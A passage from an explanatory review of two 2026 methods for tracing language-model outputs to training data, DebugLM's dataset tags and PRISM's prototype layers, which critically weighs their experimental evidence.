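Mo and colleagues traced datasets because developers usually fix problems by removing or reweighting whole sources. They trained two models with 8 billion weights on five datasets, including medical advice, unsafe conversations and questions about fictional authors. On new questions, the models named the right dataset about 96 percent of the time on average. The method also did better than the others in finer tests, which used separate tags for 199 fictional authors and 14 categories of unsafe content.

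However, a separate classifier with only 1 billion weights averaged 98 percent or more on the main test. It had no information about how the larger models produced their answers, so a classifier can do well just by recognising what kind of text belongs to each dataset. A model that labels every medical answer with the medical dataset would usually be right, even if it had learned the relevant fact in pretraining.

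Mo and colleagues argue that their models do more than this. When they turned open questions into multiple-choice ones, text searches failed because they had only a single letter to work with, while the models still gave mostly correct tags. But the models could read the question, which may have been enough to identify the dataset.

Mo and colleagues also trained the models to refuse questions from a dataset when its tag appears in the prompt. This worked almost perfectly, but it shows that the models learned when to refuse, not that the dataset caused the answers they would otherwise have given. The main experiments compare tags with known labels and don't retrain a model without one of the datasets. A better test would use two datasets on the same subject, retrain the model without one, and check whether the tags predicted which answers changed.

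Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, instead change how a model computes its predictions. Their design, PRISM, has a set of prototypes, which are vectors that stand for recurring patterns in the training text. For each token, the model selects the few prototypes most similar to its last hidden state and adds up their effects on the scores of possible next tokens:

$$\ell=Wr+\sum_{i}a_i\,Wp_i$$

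Here $\ell$ is the list of token scores, $p_i$ is a prototype, $a_i$ is how active it is, and $W$ converts a vector into token scores. The remainder $r$ is what the prototypes don't explain. Two extra terms in the training loss keep every prototype close to the hidden states of real training tokens, so that each has similar passages nearby.

For example, one prototype becomes active after "San" in place names and raises the scores of "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". A developer can see exactly how much the prototype contributed to a prediction and read the training passages nearest to it. PRISM does this for one token at a time. Ley and colleagues leave tracing a whole answer to particular documents for future work.

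They tested whether prototypes affect the output by suppressing some of them. In a model with 1.6 billion weights, they picked 86 of the 16,384 prototypes for their association with sexual content. Suppressing these lowered the average rating for sexual content, given by another language model on a scale of 0 to 2, from 0.67 to 0.15, while text quality stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the prototypes contribute to the behaviour. It doesn't show that the passages near a prototype taught it to the model, because similar passages can end up near a prototype without doing much to shape it.

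Ley and colleagues also compute influence scores using only the prototypes. By storing a short record for each training token, they ranked training text 470 times as fast as EK-FAC on a model with 124 million weights. The rankings overlapped substantially with EK-FAC's, which the researchers treat as a reference rather than the truth. Agreement between two estimates is weaker evidence than correctly predicting what happens when developers remove the text and retrain the model.

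The largest PRISM model trained about 3 percent more slowly than an ordinary model. After training on 10 billion tokens, it matched the ordinary model's average accuracy on one corpus and was 2.4 percentage points behind on another.

Developers have to decide early whether to use either approach. DebugLM needs tagged data during training, so it can't explain a finished model. Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an existing model by fine-tuning it, but the patterns were clearer when the model had trained with prototypes from the start.
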